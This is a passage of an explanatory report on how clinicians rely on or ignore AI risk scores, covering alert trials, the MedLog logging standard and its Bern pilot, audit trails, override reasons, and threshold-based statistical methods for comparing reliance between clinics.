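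Unlike the Berlin doctors, the dispatchers requested each comparison by pressing a button, so disagreement with the score diluted the effect. On average, following the score would have worked better than overriding it, which suggests under-reliance. But this estimate comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, and vital signs are an incomplete measure of need. A dispatcher might reasonably send the ambulance first to a patient in severe pain whose pulse and breathing are normal.

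### A pop-up against a passive display

If clinicians do not open a score, a hospital can show it to them automatically. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between August 2022 and February 2023. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics screened every patient for suicide risk.

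When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics to estimate the patient's chance of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. An estimate of 2% or higher triggered an alert, which happened in 596 of 7,732 visits. These visits were randomly assigned to one of two types of alert. In 289 visits, the clinician saw a pop-up with a suggestion to assess the patient's risk in person. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel of the health record, and the pop-up opened only if the clinician hovered over them.

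| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Passive display (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up got more clinicians to respond, with an odds ratio of 17.7 for choosing to screen (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). But the first row includes only choices made in the alert window, so a clinician who noticed the side panel and asked the patient about suicide would not be counted. Only about half of the decisions to screen after a pop-up led to a documented assessment, compared with 11 of 12 after the passive display. Some clinicians may have chosen "screen" to close the window, or assessed the patient without writing it down.

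A year earlier, with no alert of either kind, clinicians in these clinics had documented an assessment at 8% of visits by similar patients, twice the rate with the passive display. The display alone probably did not discourage them from screening. The 11 assessments may leave out some that clinicians made without using the tool, since all 11 followed a decision recorded in it. Or the random assignment of visits may have led clinicians to expect a pop-up for high-risk patients and to take its absence as reassurance. A third group with no alert would have helped to separate these explanations.

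Walsh and colleagues did not measure how much time the pop-ups took or how much they irritated clinicians, but the counts give some idea of the burden. Of the 289 pop-ups, 168 led to no decision to screen. The pop-ups interrupted clinicians about 2.6 times for each decision to screen gained over the passive display, and 5.5 times for each documented assessment gained.

That is a small drawback because the 71 clinicians saw an average of only about four pop-ups each in six months. The same design might do much worse in a clinic where pop-ups are routine. Doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for some other purpose.

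Hospitals can also prompt clinicians outside the visit. In a cancer trial led by Manz, which Osmanodja and colleagues contrast with their own, clinicians received weekly lists of patients with a high predicted risk of death, emails comparing how often they and their peers discussed prognosis and wishes with such patients, and, unless they opted out, text reminders before appointments. According to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.62, well below the 4.4 that these percentages imply, so other changes probably explain part of the rise. Because clinicians received all three together, it is unclear from the trial how much the risk score contributed or whether the emails and reminders would have worked without it.

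### Use later in the working day

Clinicians may also use a score less as the day goes on. At Johns Hopkins, they responded to sepsis alerts more often during the day shift than at other times. In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) looked at time of day in primary care, using 2.8 million alerts from a New York health system. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of the alerts, which covered topics such as vaccinations, screening and medication.

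During working hours, the odds that a clinician acted on an alert fell by about 3% each hour, after adjustment for alert type and clinician. At that rate, if clinicians acted on 16% of alerts at 8 a.m., they would act on about 13% at 5 p.m. The type of visit mattered more, and clinicians responded less often at follow-up visits and visits for acute illness.

Viswanadham and colleagues suggest that accumulated work or too many alerts could explain the decline. Clinicians saw an average of 6.5 alerts per visit, more than the neurology clinicians at Vanderbilt saw in six months of the trial. But the study recorded the time of day, not how long each clinician had been working, so it cannot show that fatigue was responsible. The alerts were also not AI risk scores. To find out whether reliance on a score falls during a shift, a hospital would have to compare the time of each response with the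 time the clinician started work.

### When ignoring a score is reasonable

Looking at a score is worthwhile only if it might change what the clinician does. Suppose a transplant doctor discusses dialysis with every patient whose risk of kidney failure is above 20%. If the doctor already puts a patient's risk at 60%, and the score could plausibly move that estimate anywhere from 40% to 80%, the doctor will have the conversation regardless of the score. If the doctor puts the risk at 15% and the score might raise that estimate to 50%, the score is worth looking at.

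The score may have added little to what some of the Berlin doctors already knew. Its most influential inputs were the time since the transplant, the number of transplants and two measures of kidney function, all of which a transplant doctor would probably consider anyway. The researchers did not record the doctors' own estimates, so we don't know how often the score would have differed from them. Some doctors may also have thought it harmful to bring up dialysis too early with a patient whose kidney function was poor but stable.

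Clinicians have given similar reasons elsewhere. Those interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed Epic's alert when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, because it added nothing new, or when they were not part of the patient's main team. A correct result can also arrive too late to be useful. In an emergency department described in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, an AI tool for finding fractures took about eight minutes on average to return its result. By then, a doctor might already have decided on treatment or asked a senior colleague.

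A score may also tell clinicians something new without giving them anything to do about it. In *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, health professionals wanted any new tool to come with an intervention that was easy to arrange. A GP who learns that 20 patients are likely to be admitted to hospital, but has no service to offer them, has little reason to use the score.

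These reasons justify ignoring a score for particular patients, but they do little to justify never opening it. Doctors cannot know in advance which scores will surprise them, and those who never look will not find out that the score sometimes flags patients they would have missed. Four of the ten Berlin patients whose kidneys failed needed emergency dialysis, two of them in the score group. If those two had high scores and their doctors neither looked at them nor planned for dialysis, that would be under-reliance. The survey of doctors cannot show whether this happened.

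The Vanderbilt trial also leaves it unclear whether clinicians relied too little on its pop-ups. The average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies roughly 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The researchers found no attempts in either group, and no recorded episodes of suicidal thoughts. Some may have gone unrecorded, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. The 168 pop-ups that led to no decision to screen therefore cannot all be counted as under-reliance. Asking about suicide could still have been worthwhile for some of those patients, since it takes little time and an attempt can be fatal.

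*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes how reviewers judge clinicians' decisions to override alerts about drug orders. Panels of doctors, pharmacists and nurses agree on acceptable reasons for overriding each type of alert, such as the patient having tolerated the drug before, and then check the chart to see whether the reason was true. A hospital could do the same for a risk score. For example, it could accept "already being treated for sepsis" as a good reason to dismiss an alert and then check when treatment began.

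That works only if clinicians give a reason, and those who never open the score's tab don't give one. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, reviewed 50 studies of predictive AI and found that 64% reported only technical measures such as accuracy, with no data on how the tool fitted into clinical work. The Berlin researchers did ask about use, but they had to rely on doctors to remember how often they had opened the score over the previous months.

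## MedLog and the recording of each use of a score

An ordinary health record contains test results, orders and notes, and sometimes the risk score. It usually leaves out whether the score appeared on anyone's screen, who saw it, what that person thought beforehand, and why they followed or overrode it. If a doctor orders antibiotics two hours after a high sepsis score, the record looks the same whether the doctor changed their mind because of the score, a nurse raised the alarm, or the doctor had already planned to order them.

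In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2026) propose a standard called MedLog that would fill part of this gap. They based it on syslog, the protocol that computers use to report events to a central log. Hospitals in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States have tried it on four models. The team includes employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

### What a MedLog record contains

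MedLog creates one record each time a model runs. The record has nine fields.

| Field | Contents | When the software writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, record number, server | Start of the run |
| Model | Name and version | Start of the run |
| User | The person or program that ran the model | Start of the run |
| Target | Usually the patient | Start of the run |
| Inputs | The data used, or a pointer to them | Start of the run |
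| Internal artifacts (optional) | For example, the weight of each input | During or after the run |
| Outputs | The score, explanation or advice for people to see | After the run |
| Outcomes | Clinical actions and what happened to the patient | When known |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | When given |

The first message creates the record, so one exists even if the model then fails. Later messages carry the same record number and add the remaining fields. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* lists five kinds of message: the start of a run, an internal artifact, content shown to a person, an outcome, and feedback. None is for recording what a clinician thought before seeing the score. A message that the software displayed a score also doesn't prove that anyone looked at the score.

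The "user" field can also mislead readers about who relies on a score. When a sepsis score recalculates automatically, its user is a scheduled program, but the nurse or doctor who reads the result is the one who may rely on it. Noori and colleagues want hospitals to name the people involved where possible, but acknowledge this is harder for a hospital team than for a single doctor in an outpatient clinic.

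The software that sends messages to the log cannot read from it. Staff can read only what their role allows, and the hospital keeps the full records on its own systems. It can share totals or de-identified records with other hospitals and regulators. A record can point to a scan or note instead of copying it, which limits sensitive data. Noori and colleagues suggest that pointers could also keep MedLog outside the legal medical record. A hospital would have to reconcile that with their proposal to let patients download the traces of AI use along with their other health data.

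Noori and colleagues expect a hospital to generate gigabytes to terabytes of records a day. They suggest keeping everything during a pilot or after a model update, and later keeping only a sample or the records that meet some risk criterion. They warn that a risk criterion would leave out low-risk uses, which might reveal automation bias that develops slowly. It would also hide omission errors, because the hospital would discard the records of patients whom a score wrongly marks as safe. The Vietnamese pilot, for example, created a record only when a model put the probability of severe tetanus above 50%, so its 3,406 records cannot show which patients got worse without an alert. MedLog also cannot capture clinicians' use of chatbots on their own phones.

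### BEACON in Bern

The Swiss pilot logged every prediction made by BEACON, a model at the University Hospital of Bern that warns intensive care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing may be about to fail. BEACON recalculates every five minutes, and the pilot produced 223,840 records for 212 patients over 114 days.

Clinicians had complained about frequent alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already at the bedside. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending them to physicians.

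Nobody at the bedside had noticed a more dangerous problem, which was that the model had apparently learned to associate a recent lactate test with high risk and the lack of one with low risk. Lactate often rises when the body's tissues lack oxygen, so doctors order the test when they are worried. Noori and colleagues looked at predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the score should have been high. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the patient's last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

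A clinician who sees a falling score could easily conclude that the patient is improving and might then put off the next lactate test, which would lower the score further. This is the reverse of the problem with Epic's first sepsis score, which rose when doctors ordered antibiotics. Showing the age of the latest test beside the score would at least warn the clinician.

The developers had tested for this effect before deployment and found it minor. But that test excluded moments when blood pressure or lactate readings were missing, which is when old data matter most. The log's averages compare different moments in 72 patients and do not follow one patient's score as it falls. Doctors probably tested less often when a patient looked well, so some of those low scores may reflect other reassuring measurements. The records also don't show whether any clinician saw a falling score and felt reassured.

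The log gives some evidence that clinicians responded to alarms. They ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). As Noori and colleagues point out, the doctor may have independently noticed the deterioration that triggered the alarm. The pilot was part of a randomised trial but covered only patients whose clinicians received the alarms. The hospital could distinguish between the two explanations by also logging hidden alarms during the trial's control periods.

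BEACON's accuracy differed between patient groups. The AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. For respiratory failure it was 0.87 in women and 0.89 in men, and it fell from 0.97 in patients under 50 to 0.82 in those 65 or over. Clinicians who give the respiratory failure alarms the same weight at every age may rely on them too much for older patients, too little for younger ones, or both.

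Noori and colleagues kept a running total, called a CUSUM, to check whether the gap between the sexes was growing. For each 18-day period, they added the amount by which the gap exceeded the sum of its usual size and a small allowance. In early February 2026, the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.311 and the total reached 0.231, just above the warning level of 0.225. The total then fell, and the researchers attributed the spike to small samples. That is plausible, since only 64 of the patients were women, or about 11 per period. The usual size also came from only two periods, so the warning level was uncertain.

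A log is more useful for studying reliance when it includes clinicians' opinions. In the Vietnamese pilot, a doctor who was not treating the patients judged the alerts as they arrived. For one patient, the doctor dismissed or was unsure about five alerts in the six hours before the patient's tetanus became severe. These may be cases of under-reliance, and identifying them required the alert, the doctor's opinion and the later outcome.

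### Clicks, views and times

Most hospitals already have another source in the audit trail that their health record system keeps for security, which logs who opened or changed what, and when. Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson (2026), in *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery*, give the example of an emergency physician who opens a brain-vessel scan at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The trail records the time, the user and their role, the patient, the action and perhaps the workstation. This could be an ordinary review or a sign of poor coordination, depending on what the rest of the team had done by then.

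*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) used audit logs to follow 799 alerts that a Massachusetts medical group sent to the electronic inboxes of 75 primary care clinicians in 2010 and 2011. The alerts concerned the medicines of patients who had just left hospital. Someone other than the intended clinician opened 21.5% of them. When the intended clinician opened an alert, they went on to the patient's chart within five minutes only 34% of the time. But by the end of the next day, the clinicians had taken some action in the patient's record after 538 of the 799 alerts, or 67%.

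The apparent response thus doubles when the researcher allows more time and counts alerts that colleagues opened. Neither figure measures reliance, because a clinician may open a recently discharged patient's chart for many reasons, and some alerts were informational and required no action. When clinicians did not open the chart, the alert stayed on their screen for a median of 15 seconds. That is long enough to read a short message, but the trail does not show whether the clinician read it or was doing something else, such as answering the phone.

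Interpreting the audit trail also takes work. Amroze and colleagues had to create simulated patients, have a physician click through their charts, and search the logs for the codes those clicks produced. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* recommends checking conclusions from audit logs by observing clinicians at work. This would be especially important for a score in a patient list or side panel, because the trail may show that a doctor opened the page but not whether they looked at the score.

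### Why override reasons are unreliable

Many alerts require clinicians to choose a reason before overriding them. The studies below concern alerts about drugs and blood pressure, not AI risk scores, but the alert windows work in much the same way.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Doctors had to pick a reason from a menu, but they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected" 38% of the time and "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that they overrode the alert, 43% of the time. Of the 13,461 explanations they typed, 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". Yet when two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides, they judged 79% of them appropriate, so a useless reason doesn't imply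 a bad decision.

A sensible reason for overriding an alert may also be untrue. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked the charts for 121 otherwise acceptable overrides where clinicians had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended". Only 43 of the patients (36%) had the monitoring. The researchers had picked the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the figure may be higher among other clinicians.

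Even an accepted alert is hard to interpret. Samal, Chen and colleagues studied a pop-up that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure (*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, 2025). Clinicians overrode it 60% of the time. In another 15% of cases they chose "remind me next visit", the only way to close the window without accepting the advice or giving a reason. They signed only about a third of the recommended orders they accepted.

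The alert had more effect than these clicks suggest. Clinicians who saw it placed and signed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the trial's control group, where the alert stayed hidden. They apparently read the advice, closed the window and placed the order elsewhere. In four cases, clinicians also seem to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake, and one patient found an unfamiliar medicine on their list.

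Asking clinicians for a reason when they override a score can alter how much they rely on it, because overriding becomes more work than following. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a simulated diagnostic tool for psychologists that deliberately requires a short attestation to override the AI but only one click to agree with it. This design may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives clinicians in a hurry an incentive to agree with a wrong score. A fairer design would require the same effort for either choice.

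### Reach, adoption and appropriateness

*Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (Hong, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) contains working definitions for an audit. It describes an opioid-overdose alert that 13 University of Florida clinics began using in April 2025. The alert appears when a clinician signs an opioid prescription for a patient with a high risk score, and it includes a question about naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

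| Measure | Working definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (the protocol calls it "penetration") | Share of high-risk patients with at least one alert, and share of clinicians who encountered one | Whether the clinician read it |
| Adoption | Share of alerts that led to an accepted naloxone order | Whether the clinician would have ordered it anyway |
| Appropriateness | Share of alerts overridden for each reason | Whether the alert was right |

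The protocol also counts orders that clinicians accept and then delete, which guards against the problem that Samal and colleagues found. But the trial has no randomised control group. One version of the alert also has "Order Naloxone" already selected, so high adoption could partly reflect that default.

"Appropriateness" here means whether clinicians found the alert relevant, and their answers affect how soon they see it again. If they choose "Patient not present/not the right time", the alert can return after a week. "Patient declined" silences it for six months, and "Patient has naloxone" or "Alert not relevant" for a year. A clinician who is tired of the alert has a reason to pick one of the last two. A click on "Patient has naloxone" also counts in the trial's main outcome as evidence that the patient has the drug, so a click made to close the window could count as a success.

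This alert would be hard to judge by outcomes. Hong and colleagues expect about 1 in 333 flagged patients to overdose within three months, compared with 1 in 2,600 patients overall. Nearly every alert would count as false if judged by overdoses, but offering those patients naloxone could still be sensible. An audit would need to define the right decision as well as the outcome.

### The smallest useful record

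The experimental measures that Raees and Papangelis reviewed combine the person's decision, the AI's advice and the correct answer. To separate over-reliance from under-reliance on a ward, a hospital needs all three for each case and also has to know whether the clinician saw the score.

| Information | Why the audit needs it | Place in MedLog |
|---|---|---|
| What the score indicated | To know what following it would mean | Outputs |
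| Whether the clinician saw it, and when | To separate rejecting a score from never seeing it | Outputs, for display only |
| The clinician's judgement beforehand | To separate a change of mind from agreement | No dedicated place |
| The decision afterwards | To see whether the judgement changed | Outcomes |
| The right decision, by a rule fixed in advance | To know whether the change helped | Outcomes, after review |

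A doctor may write that sepsis is unlikely, then see an alert and start antibiotics. If a later review finds no sepsis and no other need for the drugs, the doctor over-relied on the alert. If the doctor saw the alert but did not treat a patient who had sepsis, the doctor under-relied on it. A doctor who never saw the alert did not reject it, so the hospital should fix the display before trying to change the doctor's attitude.

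The list leaves out the clinician's reason for the decision. A reason can help explain an error, but the five items are enough to identify one, and clinicians' stated reasons are too unreliable to require every time. However, the hospital would have to collect the same information for some patients below the alert threshold, or it would miss omission errors.

The most obvious objection is the extra work. Khan and Schnipper's *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a count of 53,106 pop-ups a month in the inpatient wards of one academic health system. Clinicians spent about 71 hours on them, or just under five seconds each. A ten-second question before every pop-up would add about 148 hours a month. Asking it before a random one in 20 would add about seven hours and could still produce about 2,650 answers. But clinicians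 may answer carelessly. One clinician interviewed for the study said of alerts that arrive at a busy moment, "you might click through it because you're not paying as much attention".

The question could also change what it is supposed to measure. A nurse who has to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis will start thinking about sepsis before any alert appears. Random sampling helps here too, because the hospital can compare decisions between cases where it asked and cases where it did not.

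The other objection is surveillance. Eberhard and colleagues distinguish using audit trails to study teams and workflows from using them to assess, discipline or score individual clinicians. They consider the second use high-risk and want it to require separate justification and oversight. A record of reliance would be more sensitive than a list of clicks, since it would include each clinician's mistaken first judgements. Clinicians who expect their managers to read it might answer "unsure" every time, or might follow the score because an override would draw attention to them, which would increase the over-reliance the audit was meant to detect.

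Noori and colleagues recommend that clinicians have a strong voice in governing the log and that hospitals set their analysis plans in advance, to make it harder to improve the recorded figures without improving care. Hospitals could also replace names with permanent codes and keep the key from managers. Deleting the codes would protect clinicians better, but the hospital could no longer tell whether a department's errors came from most of its staff or from two or three people.

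## Comparing reliance between clinics from routine records

Few hospitals record what clinicians thought before they saw a score, so anyone comparing clinics usually has to work from scores, orders and outcomes. For example, two clinics, A and B, might use the same risk score and alert threshold and each have 100 flagged patients. If Clinic A treats 90 of them and Clinic B treats 20, these figures don't establish that A's clinicians rely on the score too much or that B's rely on it too little.

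### From prediction to outcome

Before a score can affect a patient, software has to calculate and display it, a clinician has to take it into account and decide what to do, and staff have to carry out the decision. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, give the later steps separate rates: how often clinicians take the score into account, how often their decisions match its recommendation, and how often staff carry out those decisions.

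Clinic B's 20% could come from any of these steps. The table shows three possibilities, assuming for simplicity that nobody treats a flagged patient without considering the score.

| | Scores unread | Scores overridden | Treatment not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clinician considered the score | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Clinician decided to treat | 20 | 20 | 80 |
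| Patient received treatment | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Clinicians who override 80 scores may distrust the software, or they may have good reasons to disagree with it. If the scores go unread, the clinic needs a better display, and if patients don't receive treatment, it may need more staff. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a sepsis alert at the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian. The alert would put patients on a watch list for a physician assistant, who can check only a limited number per shift. If the physician assistant has time for 20 patients and the software flags 100, the clinic will act on 20% of its alerts even if the physician assistant trusts every one.

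The score may have had little effect on Clinic A's 90%, since its doctors might have treated the same patients anyway. A conference poster, *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, reports on 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. For 22% of them, the alert fired after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. An auditor who only matched alerts with treatments would count all of these alerts as followed.

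Even when clinicians' true rates of following the score are the same, their patients' outcomes can differ. Yang and colleagues give an example with two equal groups of patients, in which treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in one group and has no effect in the other. Clinicians who follow the score for 90% of the patients who benefit and 50% of the rest follow it 70% of the time overall. Clinicians who follow it for 50% of the patients who benefit and 90% of the rest have the same overall rate, but 4 more of every 100 of their patients will have the bad outcome.

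### What three kinds of records can show

A hospital can learn different things about these steps depending on whether it has started using the score and whether it has recorded that use. Yang and colleagues distinguish three situations.

| Situation | What the records can show | What they leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Score not in use | Whom it would have flagged, and how clinicians treated those patients without it | How clinicians would respond to it |
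| Score in use, with a record of whether the clinician considered it | Care with and without the score | Whether an untreated patient reflects an override or a failure to deliver, unless the clinician's decision is also on record |
| Score in use, with no such record | Treatments and outcomes for an unlabelled mixture of both | Whether the score played any part in a given decision |

As in MedLog, a record that the score appeared on a screen does not show that the clinician considered it. Knowing that they did would still not make the comparison fair, because clinicians at different clinics may consult the score for different kinds of patients.

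Most hospitals do not record whether clinicians use risk scores. They can recalculate old scores and compare them with the treatments patients received, but neither a match nor a mismatch proves whether clinicians used the scores. To find out whether the scores changed decisions, hospitals need a comparison group of similar patients who had no alert.

### Patients on either side of the threshold

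The alert threshold can supply that group. A patient with a score of 66 is much like a patient with a score of 64, but if the threshold is 65, only the patient at 66 triggers an alert. If clinicians treat many more patients just above the threshold than just below it, the alert is probably the reason. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, call the jump in treatment the take-up effect. With *S* for the score, *c* for the threshold and *A* = 1 for a treated patient, it is

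take-up effect = lim(*s*↓*c*) P(*A* = 1 | *S* = *s*) − lim(*s*↑*c*) P(*A* = 1 | *S* = *s*)

The two terms are the treatment rates as scores approach the threshold from above and from below. Researchers usually estimate them by fitting one line to patients in a narrow window above the threshold and another to patients in a narrow window below it, then measure the gap between the lines at the threshold.

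Suppose the two clinics have these treatment rates near the threshold:

| | Just below | Just above | Take-up effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 89% | 90% | 1 point |
| Clinic B | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

Clinic A treats nearly everyone at this level of risk, with or without an alert. Clinic B treats few of these patients, but the alert changes far more of its decisions. Reliance means how far decisions change because of the score, so Clinic B relies on the alert more than Clinic A does. This comparison does not establish whether either clinic relies on it appropriately.

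Researchers can also divide the jump in outcomes by the take-up effect, which gives the effect of treatment on the patients whose treatment depended on the threshold. Cattaneo and Titiunik illustrate this with a study by Goulden and colleagues of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Guidance recommended a CT scan with contrast dye above a cut-off, usually 500, and the researchers wanted to know whether the dye harmed the kidneys. The estimated effect on a standard measure of kidney function was −0.1 for crossing the cut-off and −0.4 for having the scan, and neither differed significantly from zero. The ratio of these estimates implies that crossing the cut-off raised the share of patients scanned by roughly 25 points, so doctors followed the rule for some patients but not for many others.

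That study also shows why researchers compare patients close to the cut-off. Across the whole sample, patients above the cut-off were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50. Near the cut-off, the age difference was much smaller.

The method assumes that patients just above and just below the threshold would have fared similarly without the alert. This fails if staff can move particular patients across the threshold, for example by repeating a borderline measurement. Doctors' orders raised Epic's first sepsis score, and with such a score a patient may land just above the threshold because treatment has already begun. An analysis should therefore exclude patients whose treatment started before their score reached the threshold. The method also requires that nothing else changes at the threshold, such as eligibility for a transfer. Calculating the effect of treatment on outcomes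 further requires that the alert affects patients only through that treatment.

Researchers can partly check the assumptions. The number of patients, their ages and how ill they are should not jump at the alert threshold, and there should be no effect at made-up thresholds where no alert fires. A failed check suggests that an assumption may be wrong, though passing them all does not prove that the assumptions hold.

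Even a sound analysis covers only patients near the threshold. It measures the effect of the alert but not of the number on a dashboard, because a doctor would respond about equally to a 64 and a 66. Many medical scores take only whole values, so no patients are arbitrarily close to the threshold. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik, 2023) describes methods for that case. Hospitals also retrain models and move thresholds. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier (2025) proposes a version of the analysis that allows for such changes, but has tested it only in simulations.

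### The Stanford deterioration alert

Stanford Hospital in California used Epic's Deterioration Index, which scores inpatients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At a score of 65, the software sent the patient's nurse and doctor an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist, but it didn't require any particular treatment. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients on four general wards in 2021 and 2022. Their main analysis used the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold.

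The outcome was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. At the threshold, the alert lowered the share of patients with one of these by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimate for deaths was a reduction of 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase. Age and existing illness did not jump at the threshold. Outcomes also did not jump significantly among patients whose scores the software had calculated silently, which supports the idea that the alert caused the reduction. But the effect on the combined outcome was not statistically significant with windows wider than nine points on each side.

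Gallo and colleagues measured outcomes, not the jump in treatment, so the study does not show how many decisions the alert changed. Two of those outcomes, calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care, are also clinicians' decisions. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may feel able to manage without calling anyone, which would lower the count even if the patient were no healthier.

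Using each patient's highest score creates another problem. Suppose a patient reaches 66, triggers an alert and gets better care, so the score peaks there instead of climbing to 80. The analysis compares this patient with others whose scores peaked at 64 without help and would never have reached 80. Gallo and colleagues expected this to make the alert look less effective than it was. They also found little delay between patients' first score of 65 or more and their highest score.

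*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows mathematically that the bias can go either way. If alerts only lower later scores, or only raise them, the number of patients jumps at the threshold, and the size of the jump limits the bias. For example, with 100 patients per point just below the threshold and 105 just above it, the bias in a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 5/105, or about 4.8 percentage points. If alerts lower some scores and raise others, perhaps because closer monitoring picks up more abnormal readings, the two effects can cancel out in the patient count and still distort the result. In one of Hait's invented examples, an alert that lowers risk by four points appears to raise it by one.

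Hait suggests grouping patients by their first score, which no alert has yet influenced, and allowing for those who trigger an alert later. This method gives the right answer if early and late alerts have the same effect. Hait did not reanalyse the Stanford data.

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey later used the same index in 11 hospitals and sent alerts to rapid response teams' phones, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment. The raw percentages imply a fall of about 24% in the odds, so measured differences between the patients explain part of the change, and unmeasured differences may explain more. Stanford's estimate for deaths is too imprecise to contradict a fall of 4.5 points.

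Comparing alerts that clinicians acted on with alerts they ignored is a much weaker design. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, did this for 2,906 patients with an alert. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% (about 15) of the 1,409 patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% (about 31) of the rest. Patients who had an arrest before anyone could respond would seem to fall in the ignored group, and eight such patients would be enough to create the whole difference.

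Researchers at the University of Wisconsin are applying the threshold method to an outcome closer to reliance. Their software flags older emergency patients at high risk of falling, and the main outcome is whether patients complete a referral to a falls clinic. The study is planned for three emergency departments, so it could show whether the jump at the threshold differs between them. CenterWatch's *Effectiveness of an Automated Falls-Risk Screening and Referral Tool* listed the study as recruiting in February 2026.

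### Comparing many clinics fairly

Clinics with different patients can have very different response rates even if their clinicians behave identically. Suppose clinicians everywhere act on 80% of alerts for patients without a known diagnosis and on 20% of alerts for patients who already have one. A clinic will then act on 65% of its alerts if three-quarters of its flagged patients have no diagnosis, but on 35% if one-quarter have no diagnosis.

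A fair comparison of reliance between clinics adjusts for patients' age, illnesses, vital signs and risk score. It should adjust only for what was known before the alert, because later tests and treatments may be responses to it. Whether to adjust for workload is harder to decide, because doing so helps to isolate clinicians' judgement but also removes from the comparison a difference that the hospital may be able to fix.

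Chance is the next problem, especially for small clinics. A funnel plot shows each clinic's rate against its number of patients, with limits that narrow as the number grows. For an average rate *p* and a clinic with *n* flagged patients, the limits are approximately *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% limits and 3.09 for 99.8% limits. With an average of 50%, they are:

| Flagged patients | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
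|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% to 70% | 19% to 81% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 35% to 65% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 42% to 58% |

A clinic that acts on 65% of its alerts is unremarkable if it has 25 patients but a clear outlier if it has 400. Among 45 clinics that behave identically, about two will fall outside the 95% limits by chance, so it is safer to investigate only those outside the wider limits. Clinicians in Mayo Clinic's ECG trial had about four flagged patients each, too few to compare individuals fairly. Control charts apply similar limits to results over time. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses them to detect when a model's performance has changed.

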